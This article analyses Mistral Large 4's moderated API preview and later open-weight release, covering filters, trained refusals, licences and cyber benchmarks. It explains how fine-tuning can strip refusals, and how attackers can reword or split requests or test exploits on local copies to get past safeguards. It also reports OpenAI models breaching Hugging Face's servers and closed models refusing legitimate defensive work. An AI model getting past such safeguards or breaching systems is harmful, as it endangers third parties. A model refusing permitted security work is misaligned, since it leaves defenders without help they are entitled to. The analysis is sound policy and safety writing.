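# Mistral Large 4: a moderated API preview before the release of open weights

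## What is the difference between API access and open weights?

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and writes text in reply. The French company Mistral widened access to it in two steps in October 2026, an approach called a staged release. From 6 October, anyone could send requests over the internet to the model on Mistral's own servers, and Mistral blocked or limited some of what people asked of it. On 29 October, Mistral published the model for anyone to download. The two steps look much alike to someone who only wants a question answered, but they differ a great deal in what Mistral can still do if somebody misuses the model or if Mistral changes its mind.

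### Weights and servers

A downloaded model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, using a huge amount of text, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. To produce an answer, a computer splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and does a long series of multiplications with the weights to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Software that does this is freely available. Nearly everything that makes one model better or worse than another is in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Large 4's weights fit on an ordinary external hard drive. They take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per weight, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running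 models on one's own machine.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model under the developer's licence. With API (application programming interface) access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer's software sends a request to a server, which runs the model and returns only the answer.

Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can filter each request and answer with separate software, often a smaller model trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. An API whose provider blocks or limits some requests or answers is a moderated API, and Mistral ran one for the preview. A provider can also log requests and search them later for patterns that aren't visible in any single request. It can cap how much one customer uses, or close the account of somebody who keeps asking for malware. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*,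 reports that Mistral noticed some cyber misuse in its traffic and began adjusting its safeguards, so the company evidently monitored that traffic to some degree.

The provider can also replace the model. Mistral (2025) gives 31 October 2026 as the deprecation date of its previous flagship, Large 3, and names Large 4 as the replacement. Deprecation is usually a step towards retirement, and a company that has tuned a product to the old model will have to retest it on the new one. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, argues that companies can build their cyber defences on an open-weight model without fearing that it will suddenly disappear (Ortiz, 2026). Large 3, for example, was also open-weight, so anyone who kept a copy can continue to run it.

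### What a download ends

A provider has these powers only over models running on its own servers. Once someone downloads the weights, Mistral cannot filter or log their use of that copy, cut off access by closing an account, or swap the model for another. Mistral keeps these powers over its own API, which continues alongside the published weights. It also keeps some legal control through the licence, which binds companies but does little to restrain anonymous individuals.

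Releasing the weights sometimes moves Mistral's powers over users to someone else instead of ending them. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites documentation that calls for eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips to run the standard version, and concludes that most teams will need a data centre or a hosting company. A team that uses a hosting company is back on an API, and the host can filter, log and suspend by its own rules instead of Mistral's.

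Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Mistral could delete the files from Hugging Face, the site where it posted them, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. Other people would still have their copies, and Mistral has no way of finding them all. Some of those copies are also public. Unsloth offers ten converted versions of Large 4, most of which store the weights less precisely to save space. The smallest takes up 233 gigabytes, should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, and picks the same next token as the original about 91% of the time. The eight-chip requirement is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, at least for someone who will accept a somewhat worse model.

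This matters most when a problem is discovered late. A provider that learns its model gives dangerous help can start blocking that help for every API user within a day. Once the weights are public, it can only publish a better version and ask people with existing copies to switch, which anyone who wants to use the model for an attack has good reason not to do. Cornelißen notes that Mistral intends to tighten Large 4's safeguards over the coming months, but people who run the weights themselves will get those updates only with new versions.

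### Trained refusals and server filters

Two mechanisms can stop a model from helping with a harmful request. Filters run on the server, outside the model. Refusals are the model's own responses, and it learns them in training. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, and this adjusts the weights until declining becomes the likely response. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the trained refusals but not the server's filters.

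A borderline request shows how the two interact. Suppose a company depends on an open-source C library, and someone reports that a malformed file can crash it. A security engineer at the company asks the model to build such a file to prove the flaw is real, and then to write a patch. Defenders do this routinely, but the same file may also be the first piece of a working attack, and it is hard to tell from the request who is asking.

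On a moderated API, the request can fail in three places. An input filter may block it before it reaches the model, the model may refuse it, or the model may write the file and an output filter may withhold it. The engineer may see much the same unhelpful result each time and be unable to tell which layer was responsible. Mistral's account of its competitors doesn't separate model refusals from filtering. In its October announcement, Mistral writes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, score near zero on a test of this task because they refuse it. Mistral then blames "safety filters in closed models" for blocking such work. Refusals, filters or both could produce that score.

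Some organisations had a third kind of access during the preview. Mistral gave cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This seems to mean that they used the same weights behind looser filters. In that case, if one of them sent the engineer's request, the outcome would depend mainly on whether the model itself refused.

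With downloaded weights, the model's trained refusal is the only safeguard unless the engineer's company installs its own filters. It would probably not block this request. Mistral reports that the preview model scored 82% on the test that asks a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, and a model that usually refused could not have scored that high. If the model did refuse, the engineer could reword the request or write standing instructions that explain what the company does. If that failed, the company could fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples in which it complies, until the refusals fade. An attacker could use the same methods.

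Mistral does claim that the trained layer is strong against plainly malicious requests. In its post on the release of the weights, Mistral credits the model's "built-in guardrails" with an average refusal rate of 96.6% on the cyber-related prompts of three test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and says this is the highest rate it measured among open models. Maier objects that anyone can fine-tune safety training away once the weights are public, and that none of the refusal numbers measures this. That seems right, because the 96.6% describes the model as Mistral published it, and an attacker can modify it. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes more hardware than running it, so for now well-funded people are best placed to remove the refusals. This is somewhat reassuring about casual misuse, but less so about organised crime or hostile states.

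### Mistral and Large 4

Mistral, a Paris-based company founded in April 2023, sells models and related services to businesses and governments. The company says its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300 under Lample (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Much of its pitch rests on what it calls sovereign AI, meaning that customers control the model they use and where their data goes. Open weights are one way to deliver that, and a European API that Mistral runs from end to end under European law is another.

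Large 4, which Mistral nicknames "le Chonk", is its largest model so far. Mistral says it has 1.05 trillion parameters, used here to mean the same as weights, and describes the design as a mixture of experts. In a dense model, practically every weight is used to process every token. In a mixture of experts, many of the model's layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest, and the layer then combines their outputs. Training determines which tokens each expert processes, so an expert need not specialise in a subject that a person would recognise. Maier reports that Large 4 sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

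This design is meant to let a model grow without a proportional increase in the computation it does for each token. A computer that serves Large 4 quickly has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of them. But it uses only about 49 billion of them to compute each token, a little under 5%. (Four experts out of 128 would be about 3%. The rest comes from the shared expert and the parts of the network outside the experts.) Large 3 had 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, according to Franzen. The total therefore grew by more than half, while the number active for each token grew by about a fifth.

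Many sources, including Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, give 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and the name of the download on Hugging Face ends in "A52B". Both figures are correct. As Cornelißen explains, the larger one includes the embeddings and the output layer. The embeddings are a table that turns each token into a list of numbers at the start, and the output layer turns the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Together they account for the extra 3 billion. People who compare models often leave these parts out, partly because looking up one row of a table takes almost no computation. Stanciuc writes that the model activates 52 billion parameters "for each task", which is slightly wrong because the figure applies to each token. Different tokens in a long answer go to different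 experts, so a single task can use much more of the network.

Mistral calls the model "natively multimodal", a term that applies to its input. A vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters converts images into a form that the rest of the network can process along with text. The model's output is text, including computer code, as Lample confirmed to Franzen. The context window, which is the most material the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens. This is four times the window of Large 3 and enough for several long novels or a fair-sized collection of source code. Mistral says the training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union.

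Mistral writes that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, in its own European data centres, and that it served the public preview from the same infrastructure. Franzen and Ortiz both give 4,000 GPUs, which is probably a rounded figure. Franzen adds that the training took roughly two months, or about five and a half million GPU-hours at Mistral's figure. Mistral presents this as modest next to what the large American laboratories spend. It may well be, though Franzen points out that exact comparisons are difficult because competitors do not publish complete, uniform figures for their training.

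## What happened between 6 and 29 October 2026?

### The announcement on 6 October

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, presented Large 4 at a conference in Abu Dhabi on Tuesday 6 October. *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he said the model beat its Chinese rivals in some areas, particularly cybersecurity, and that he rejected the idea that European companies cannot compete globally. The same day, Mistral published a long post about the model and opened the preview on Mistral Studio, its site for developers.

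People had been expecting a very large Mistral model for months, partly because of a joke. In June, users of X and Reddit invented a model called "Le Chaton Fat", with more than 30 trillion parameters in some versions, and posted fake benchmark charts for it. Mistral's executives told Franzen that the nickname "le Chonk" was a deliberate nod to these fans. Lample added that people could see Large 4 as a first version of the idea, with larger models to come.

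Readers of Mistral's documentation could easily have thought the weights were already out. Mistral labelled Large 4 "Public Preview" and "Open" at the top of the model's page, and below that described it in the present tense as an open-weight model. The 6 October entry in Mistral's *Changelog*, a dated list of product changes, uses the same description but adds, "Open weights are coming soon." The weights remained unreleased for the next 23 days. The licence was not yet available either. Franzen reported that Mistral expected to use its own custom licence, so a company that wanted to build on the downloaded model could not yet check the terms.

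Mistral uses the "Public Preview" label for products that it has not yet declared "Generally Available", so the label doesn't imply safety testing. On 20 October it gave the same label to its Voxtral 3 speech models. In the Large 4 announcement, Mistral separately committed to having cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities red-team the model (try to make it fail or do harm) until the weights came out.

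### Who had access, and under whose limits

The preview and the publication together created four groups of users. Mistral described the terms for vetted partners and state authorities in a single sentence that did not distinguish between them, though it may have privately agreed different terms with each.

| Who | When | What they could do | Whose limits applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users | From 6 October | Send requests through the preview API or try the model in a browser | Mistral's full moderation, plus the model's trained refusals |
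| Vetted partners and cybersecurity firms | During the preview | Use the same model with "expanded cyber capabilities" | Mistral's reduced moderation, plus the trained refusals |
| State authorities | During the preview | The same as vetted partners, as far as Mistral has said | The same as for vetted partners |
| Everyone, after publication | From 29 October | Download the weights, run them and alter them | The licence, the trained refusals until someone removes them, and any filters that the user or a hosting company adds |

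Public users had enough features to build and test a whole application during the preview. Mistral's documentation lists function calling, in which the model outputs a request for the customer's software to run a tool and then uses the result. It also lists agents, built-in tools, questions about documents, and batch processing for large numbers of requests.

Press accounts of who belonged to the second group differ slightly from Mistral's own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, writes that developers, cybersecurity firms and government agencies would get a version with fewer restrictions than the public API. Franzen also lists developers among the testers. Mistral's list does not include developers as a separate category. Some of its vetted partners may well have been developers, but an ordinary developer who signed up on Mistral Studio got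 the moderated service.

*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the October version as "a limited preview with select partners". This is wrong for the preview as a whole. Mistral invited all readers of its announcement to try the API that day, and its documentation, changelog and later post on the weights all call the preview public. The phrase does fit the access with reduced moderation, which may have been confused with the public preview.

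Very few of the selected testers can be identified. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, is one named outside tester. In its post of 29 October, Mistral quotes the firm as saying that it ran Large 4 against an internal benchmark for finding security flaws in source code. Booz Allen says that the model matched other leading cyber models on recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds, at an attractive cost. The quotation gives no figures, and Mistral chose it for a launch post, so it is weak evidence of how good the model is, though better evidence that Booz Allen tested it. Mistral does not say whether Booz Allen had reduced moderation, and searching code for flaws might not have required it.

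Mistral named no state authority in its announcement. Stanciuc noted on 29 October that the company described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Outsiders therefore don't know which countries took part, whether the authorities were cybersecurity agencies, armed forces or other bodies, or how many people they assigned to the work. Governments often prefer not to discuss such testing, so the omission isn't surprising, but it leaves outsiders with no named authority to ask about the findings.

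Some outsiders had also seen the model, or at least its answers, before 6 October. Mistral's announcement already included results from a comparison run with Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters. Professional annotators scored code from five models without knowing which model had written it, and the Large 4 preview came second. Mistral also says it worked with large companies in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries to train the model. It later thanked "early-access customers" separately from its developer community, but didn't say when their access began.

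### What the three weeks were for

Mistral and its executives gave three purposes for the interval: red-teaming, feedback from users and further training.

Mistral said the red-teaming would take place "in real-world settings". Presumably security teams would use the model on their own systems and cases, where they might find problems that a standard test set doesn't contain. The reduced moderation makes sense for this purpose, because testers learn nothing about the model from requests that a filter blocks, and the public was about to receive the model without Mistral's filters.

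On 29 October, Mistral described the work rather differently, writing that it had been working with leading cybersecurity vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". This account is mostly about how capable the model is. Checking whether the model is good at patching is useful product evaluation, but it would not necessarily reveal how much the model helps an attacker. The two kinds of testing overlap in practice, and the vetted testers may have done a good deal of adversarial work that Mistral chose not to describe.

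Mistral asked public users to send feedback over social media. Stanciuc reports that the governments and enterprises wanted more control over how long the model thinks before it answers, and that Mistral responded by adding low and medium reasoning modes to the existing high one. Stanciuc also mentions that some customers were already using Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which specialised agents look for ways into the customer's own applications and report what they find.

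The third purpose was to continue reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. Mistral had not finished this training when it opened the preview. It told Franzen that the interval would give it time to continue and to tune the final checkpoint, the version of the weights it would publish. It also warned that its benchmark results were preliminary and would probably change before the release. The score on one coding test later rose from 28% to 41%.

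Because of this training, the public downloaded different weights from those Mistral had put on its API on 6 October. Mistral does not say whether it updated the model during the preview, or whether the vetted testers ever worked with the final checkpoint.

Training progress probably did not determine the release date. In early October, Stanciuc reported Mistral's view that the gains from reinforcement learning had not begun to slow, and on 29 October Mistral wrote that they were still accelerating, "with no signs of saturation". If Mistral had been waiting for the gains to level off, it would presumably have kept training. It seems more likely that Mistral picked a date in advance and published the best checkpoint it had by then.

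### Why 27 October became 29 October

Mistral wrote in its announcement "Weights drop end of this month" and, further down, that it would release them by the end of the month. But Franzen and Stanciuc both gave an exact date, 27 October, three weeks after the announcement. Their articles appeared at the same time on 6 October, and Franzen mentions materials shared by Mistral and an interview with Lample, so Mistral probably gave both outlets the date in a briefing under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time.

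Mistral released the weights on Thursday 29 October. Stanciuc reported that afternoon that they were on Hugging Face, and Nolan also gives Thursday as the release date. merve (2026) welcomed the model on Hugging Face's blog the same day, in *Welcome Le Chonk*. Maier writes that the weights followed "as promised", which is correct by Mistral's public post, since they came out two days before the deadline it gave, but they were two days later than the date Mistral had given journalists.

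Mistral does not appear to have explained the two-day delay. It had to settle on a final checkpoint and measure it again, and on the same day it also released a compressed version that runs on fewer chips. Either task could have caused the delay, or a tester may have found something that needed fixing. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others, and two-day delays in software releases are too common to suggest a safety problem by themselves.

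### API prices

The materials that Franzen saw before the launch contained no API prices, but Mistral listed them in its documentation on 6 October. It charges by the token, with separate rates for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). A third rate covers cached input, which is text that Mistral's servers have recently processed for the same customer and don't have to process again in full. Mistral announced a two-week launch discount of 50% in its changelog.

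| US dollars per million tokens | List price | Launch price |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Cached input | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Output | 4.18 | 2.09 |

At the list price, sending 200,000 tokens of source code and getting a 10,000-token answer costs about 31 cents, including 27 cents for the input. A second question about the same code, with an equally long answer, costs about 7 cents if the servers still have the code cached. The launch discount halves both amounts.

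The two-week discount that began on 6 October should have ended on 20 October, nine days before the weights came out. But on 9 November Maier gave the API price as 0.70 for input and 2.10 for output, almost exactly the discounted launch price and about half the list price. Mistral may have extended the discount or made the lower price permanent, or Maier may have rounded the launch figures without checking whether they still applied. For cost comparisons, the list price at launch was $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output, and the lower price is certain only for the first two weeks.

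On 22 October, during the preview, Mistral also added GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to its platform at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Even with the discount, Large 4 cost more than four times as much per token.

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token, and a model that reasons at length produces more tokens. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, found the preview more than four times as expensive per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the version it released on 29 October uses fewer tokens, which would make the same task less expensive even at the same price per token.

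## What did the moderation restrict, and why does Mistral want users to set their own limits?

Mistral did not publish a list of what the preview API would block. In its announcement, Mistral mentioned moderation when it promised some testers less of it, but its changelog entry for the preview left moderation out. The best evidence of what the public API restricted is the rules for all of Mistral's hosted products and the filters Mistral offers developers.

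### Rules for hosted models

Everyone who used the preview had to follow Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect that November. It bans child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, hate speech, threats, encouragement of self-harm, scams, deliberate misinformation and invasions of privacy. Users may not give professional advice without the right qualifications, or generate content for weapons development or for running power, transport and water systems. Apart from a general ban on illegal activity, the rule that comes closest to covering hacking is a ban on phishing.

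Mistral seems to have filled this gap before the preview. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms of use, holds a version of the policy dated 11 June 2026 and last captured the page on 21 October, during the preview. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes a clause, absent from the 2025 text, that bars users from compromising the security of Mistral or any third party. The clause gives "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities" as examples and also forbids attempts to get around AI safety filters.

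Whether someone breaks this clause depends on whose security they compromise. An engineer who crashes her own copy of a C library with a malformed file hasn't compromised anyone's security, but someone who sends the same file to a stranger's server has. On this reading, Mistral allows the defensive work it says it wants to support, though a filter that processes only the request can't determine whose system the file will be used on.

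Mistral can suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, and can report them to the authorities. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) allow the company to monitor use by automated means. It may also withdraw a model it has classed as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act if it decides the risk has become unacceptable. But the 2025 usage policy excludes open models and anything customers run on their own infrastructure. If Mistral kept that exclusion in the 2026 version, the malware clause never applied to downloaded copies of Large 4.

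### Filters outside the model

Mistral has a moderation filter separate from its language models. It launched a moderation API in November 2024 and released the current classifier, Mistral Moderation 2603, in March 2026. Mistral's developer guide, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, lists eleven categories of text that the classifier can detect: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous behaviour, crime, self-harm, medical advice, financial advice, legal advice, personal information, and jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards.

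The classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each category, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. In one of Mistral's examples, the threshold for sexual content is 0.1 and a request scores 0.3, so the server returns an error without sending the request to the language model. None of the eleven categories is specifically for cybersecurity. A request for ransomware would probably score high for crime, but a request to reproduce a crash in a C library could easily pass in every category.

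Developers turn these guardrails on themselves by setting thresholds in their requests, and can disable a category by setting its threshold to 1. If the preview had used only these guardrails, any user could have turned them off, and Mistral would have had no reason to offer vetted testers reduced moderation. Mistral therefore almost certainly used another control that ordinary users couldn't change. It could have been the same classifier with thresholds that Mistral set, another classifier trained on cyber requests, or instructions that Mistral added to every request.

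Shieldstral, a small classifier that Mistral published two months before the preview, would have suited the job. Most classifiers learn a fixed list of forbidden subjects. With this one, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and supplies the text to judge. The model computes a raw score for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a probability:

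P(yes) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw score for "yes" is 2 higher than the score for "no", the probability of "yes" is about 88%. The user can choose to block everything above 50%, or only above 90%, without retraining the model. To teach the model fine distinctions, Mistral had another language model rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one policy but not a very similar one. A security company could use the model to check whether a request concerns a live target or a test copy, though the answer would depend on what the requester chose to reveal.

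There is no public evidence that Mistral used Shieldstral to moderate the preview, and the company has not linked it to Large 4's API. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, Shieldstral has no API and is available only to people who run it on their own hardware. Mistral could still run it on its own servers.

Mistral has also not disclosed which subjects the preview's moderation covered, whether it checked the model's answers as well as the requests, how many requests it blocked, or how many of those were legitimate. The last figure would be especially useful, because Mistral's main complaint about closed models is that their safeguards block legitimate security work. Mistral evidently thought its own standard moderation would interfere with such work too, since it loosened that moderation for cybersecurity firms.

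### What the vetted testers received

Vetted partners and state authorities probably used the same weights behind looser filters. If so, the "reduced moderation" and "expanded cyber capabilities" that Mistral promised them were the same change, because looser filters would let them get answers that the public couldn't. Mistral may also have given them security tools, higher usage limits, or standing instructions telling the model that the user had permission to attack a system. It has not explained either phrase or said how it vetted anyone.

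Mistral has not reported how much difference the looser limits made. Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) says only that testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance.

Mistral's later plans suggest what it thinks such customers need. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, a Russian news report on the release of the weights, writes that Mistral is preparing a separate variant of the model for vetted corporate partners. Partners will be able to use it for penetration testing, analysing vulnerabilities and imitating an attacker, but only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have expressly agreed. Ownership is therefore a condition of the contract and doesn't have to be inferred from a request.

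A separate variant would have little purpose if the published weights already did everything professional testers wanted, so Mistral probably expects the released model's trained refusals to block some legitimate work, at least until the user fine-tunes them away. But the variant could also be little more than the same weights sold with looser filters.

### The argument for leaving limits to users

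Mistral has held for some time that customers should decide what their models may do. Mistral (2024) said users could tailor its first moderation API to their own applications and safety standards. In its usage policy, the company says that technology should be "as neutral as possible" and that users should be able to define controls suited to their priorities. When it introduced Shieldstral, it argued that one set of forbidden categories cannot suit every product, because the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

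Cybersecurity is a good example of this, because defenders often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. Many vulnerability reports are wrong or exaggerated, and a file that crashes the program shows that the flaw is real. An engineer can also run the file on older versions to see which ones are affected, and on the patched version to check that the fix works. Her employer knows why she is doing this, but a model provider on another continent doesn't.

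Mistral objects to relying on a closed provider because refusals can block vulnerability research and the response to an attack, and because a company may lose access to the model in the middle of an incident. Open weights let a security team work under its own policies and keep working if the provider withdraws.

Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models anyway, so refusals mostly hinder defenders. This argument has some merit, since an honest engineer is less likely than a criminal to spend hours trying to trick a model. But jailbreaking a hosted model still takes time, and the provider may notice and close the account. These obstacles may stop many of the less determined attackers.

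Letting users set their own rules works well when they bear most of the harm from a bad choice, but in cybersecurity much of the harm falls on other people. The argument from context also has this limit, which tends to be hard to see in Mistral's examples. A hospital that runs Large 4 can set sensible rules for its own staff, but a criminal group that runs it also sets its own rules, and the people it attacks have no say in them.

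### What CyberGym-E2E measures

Mistral's main numerical evidence comes from CyberGym-E2E ("end to end"), a test within the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index in which models reproduce and patch real vulnerabilities in open-source software. The preview model scored 82%, which Mistral says is the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused and scored near zero.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Large 4 is much more skilled than these models. A refusal earns no more credit than a failed attempt. If a model refuses a fraction r of the tasks and succeeds on a fraction s of those it attempts, then

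score = (1 − r) × s

A model that refuses 98% of the tasks will score 1.8% if it succeeds on nine in ten of the rest, and 0.6% if it succeeds on only three in ten. Both scores are near zero, despite the threefold difference in skill. The near-zero scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra therefore reflect what Anthropic and OpenAI allow, and show almost nothing about how well their models would do if they attempted the tasks.

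The formula is more informative about Large 4. Since a model can attempt at most 100% of the tasks, Large 4 must have succeeded on at least 82% of those it attempted. That is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that Large 4 is better than models that barely took part. Opus 5.5 looks clearly stronger on coding, where refusals are much less of a problem. Mistral reports that human graders preferred Opus 5.5's answers to those of the released Large 4 on 78% of prompts.

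For an engineer with a broken library, a model that refuses is no more useful than one that can't do the work, so the gap is a fair measure of which model will help under ordinary access terms. Anthropic and OpenAI could close much of it without making their models more skilled, for example by relaxing the limits for customers they have vetted. Mistral did this during the preview, before it had published any weights. Refusals are therefore an argument for more permissive access, and open weights are only one way to provide it.

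The overall Cyber Index has the same problem because it includes CyberGym-E2E, so closed models that refuse that test lose points on the index. Mistral says the preview ranked among the top five models in the world on the index. The released model scored 51% overall. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model on cyber, but two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), score higher in Mistral's own chart. Stock may have meant a narrower measure, such as vulnerability reproduction.

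Cybench is another test of skill, made up of 40 exercises from security competitions. The solver usually has to break into a deliberately flawed program and recover a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to check. The preview solved 93%, or 37 of the 40, which Mistral calls one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model. Each exercise is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Competitors also often post their solutions online, so a model's training data may include them.

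LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that revised tests by Artificial Analysis support Mistral's cybersecurity claims but also show weaknesses in programming. LeMagIT adds that Orange Cyberdefense, the security business of the French telecoms group, plans to test the model in depth. Tests on a security company's own cases would show how useful the model is to defenders better than competition exercises do.

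### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 illustrates Mistral's argument about refusals. OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The team then switched to an open model from China's Z.ai.

This is better evidence that refusals can hurt defenders than a benchmark would be, because the team was dealing with a real intrusion into its own servers, where delay can be harmful, and had to change tools partway through. Stock told Nolan more generally that closed models may limit how much a customer can use them, or may refuse legitimate requests because defensive work resembles an attack.

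The breach is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in particular. The Z.ai model helped because it did not refuse the work, and a hosted model with the same policy might have helped just as much. Open weights would have mattered more if Hugging Face had wanted to keep the evidence of the intrusion on its own machines, or had feared losing access to the Z.ai model too. The breach also happened three months before Large 4 appeared, so defenders already had at least one open model that could do some of this work. Large 4 gave them a European alternative that may be more capable.

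### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The other event came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Stock says that business continuity is the top request from Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who worry that access to closed models "can be cut off". He argues that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public.

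The case for open weights is much stronger here. A more permissive policy would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because the directive stopped the service itself. A company with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them could have kept using the model. A company that uses an open model through a host could still lose that host, but unlike a customer of a closed model, it could look for another host or eventually run the model itself.

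Stock's argument that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are published also helps Mistral's Chinese competitors. Stock warned Nolan that Chinese models might become subject to export controls, but a European company that has already downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep running it even if Beijing imposed them. The company could still reasonably worry that export controls would deny it later versions, or that its own government would forbid it to use Chinese models. Stock also warned that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets, which is a separate reason to prefer Mistral, based on trust in the developer.

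### How often the model refuses harmful requests

Mistral says that Large 4 helps defenders without helping attackers much, because its built-in guardrails can tell defensive tasks from malicious ones. As evidence, it gives the average share of harmful cyber requests that several open models refused:

| Model | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, released model | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview model | about 95% |
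| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The prompts come from JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The first two are collections of harmful requests, and AgentHarm consists of harmful multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools. All three cover many kinds of harm, but Mistral used only the cybersecurity prompts and doesn't say how many there were. If there were 200, the improvement from 95% to 96.6% would come from about three prompts, which could easily be chance. The lead over Kimi K3 is also small, but the gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large to dismiss as chance.

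A refusal rate of 96.6% means that the model did not refuse 34 of every 1,000 requests. At the preview's rate of about 95%, it would be about 50. Some of those answers would probably be useless to an attacker, since a model can agree to help and then do the job badly. But someone with the weights can send thousands of requests at little cost and keep whatever works.

The 3.4% figure is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts would be 1 − 0.966^n, or 29% for ten attempts and 50% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one prompt every time and answer another every time, so repeating the same prompt may never work. But attackers can reword a request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or pretend to be a security researcher. An average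 over fixed prompts doesn't measure how often the model would answer someone who adapts to its refusals or, as Maier objected, removes them by fine-tuning.

A more basic problem is that a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily show that the model can separate attack from defence. Mistral's post on the weights presents the 96.6% refusal rate alongside the released model's strong performance on cyber benchmarks. But the prompts in the refusal tests were written to be harmful, while a request to reproduce and patch a known flaw looks like ordinary engineering, so a model that mainly responds to wording could do well on both. An attacker who wants a working exploit for a flaw in an open-source library can describe the job as a defender would, ask for a patch as well, and throw the patch away. CyberGym-E2E requires the model to both reproduce and patch the flaw, so the preview model must have reproduced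 it in at least 82% of the tasks.

A better test would give the model pairs of requests for the same technical work, one from a plausible defender and one from an attacker who has tried to sound like a defender. I expect any model to struggle with the attacker's requests, because the text may contain nothing that distinguishes them from the defender's.

### Mistral's admission about attacks

Mistral acknowledged that the model could help attackers. Cornelißen reports that the company had observed since the preview that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that it planned to tighten the safeguards. Antipov's account is similar, but adds that when Mistral monitored requests, the system refused attempts to attack live targets. Both paraphrase Mistral, in German and Russian, so it is hard to judge how strongly the company put it. Maier goes somewhat further than either,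 describing actual misuse in Mistral's traffic.

The refusals that Antipov mentions are only partly reassuring. If they happened on the moderated API, a filter may have produced some of them, and filters don't come with the weights. Even a model that always refused to attack a live target could help with most of an attack. The attacker could install a copy of the target's software on a private machine, have the model build and test an exploit there, and then use the exploit on the real target without the model's help. The requests to the model would look very much like the defensive work Mistral wants it to do.

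*Beyond the binary*, an analysis of open-weight AI by the European think tank CFG, warns that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety". Mistral's experience during the preview somewhat supports this warning, because the company learned about attempted attacks by monitoring requests on its own servers.

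## Can a three-week trial make an irreversible release safer?

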